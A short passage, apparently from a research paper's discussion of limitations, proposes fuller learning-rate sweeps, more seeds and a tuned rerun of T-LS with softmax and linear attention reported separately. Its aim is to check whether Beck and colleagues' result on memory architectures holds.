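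Each memory would need its own search over learning rates at every number of layouts, because a setting that suits 8,192 layouts may fail with two. Ten or more seeds would show whether a failure is typical or one unlucky run. Running T-LS with the same tuned agents, and reporting softmax and linear attention separately, would test whether Beck and colleagues' original result holds.
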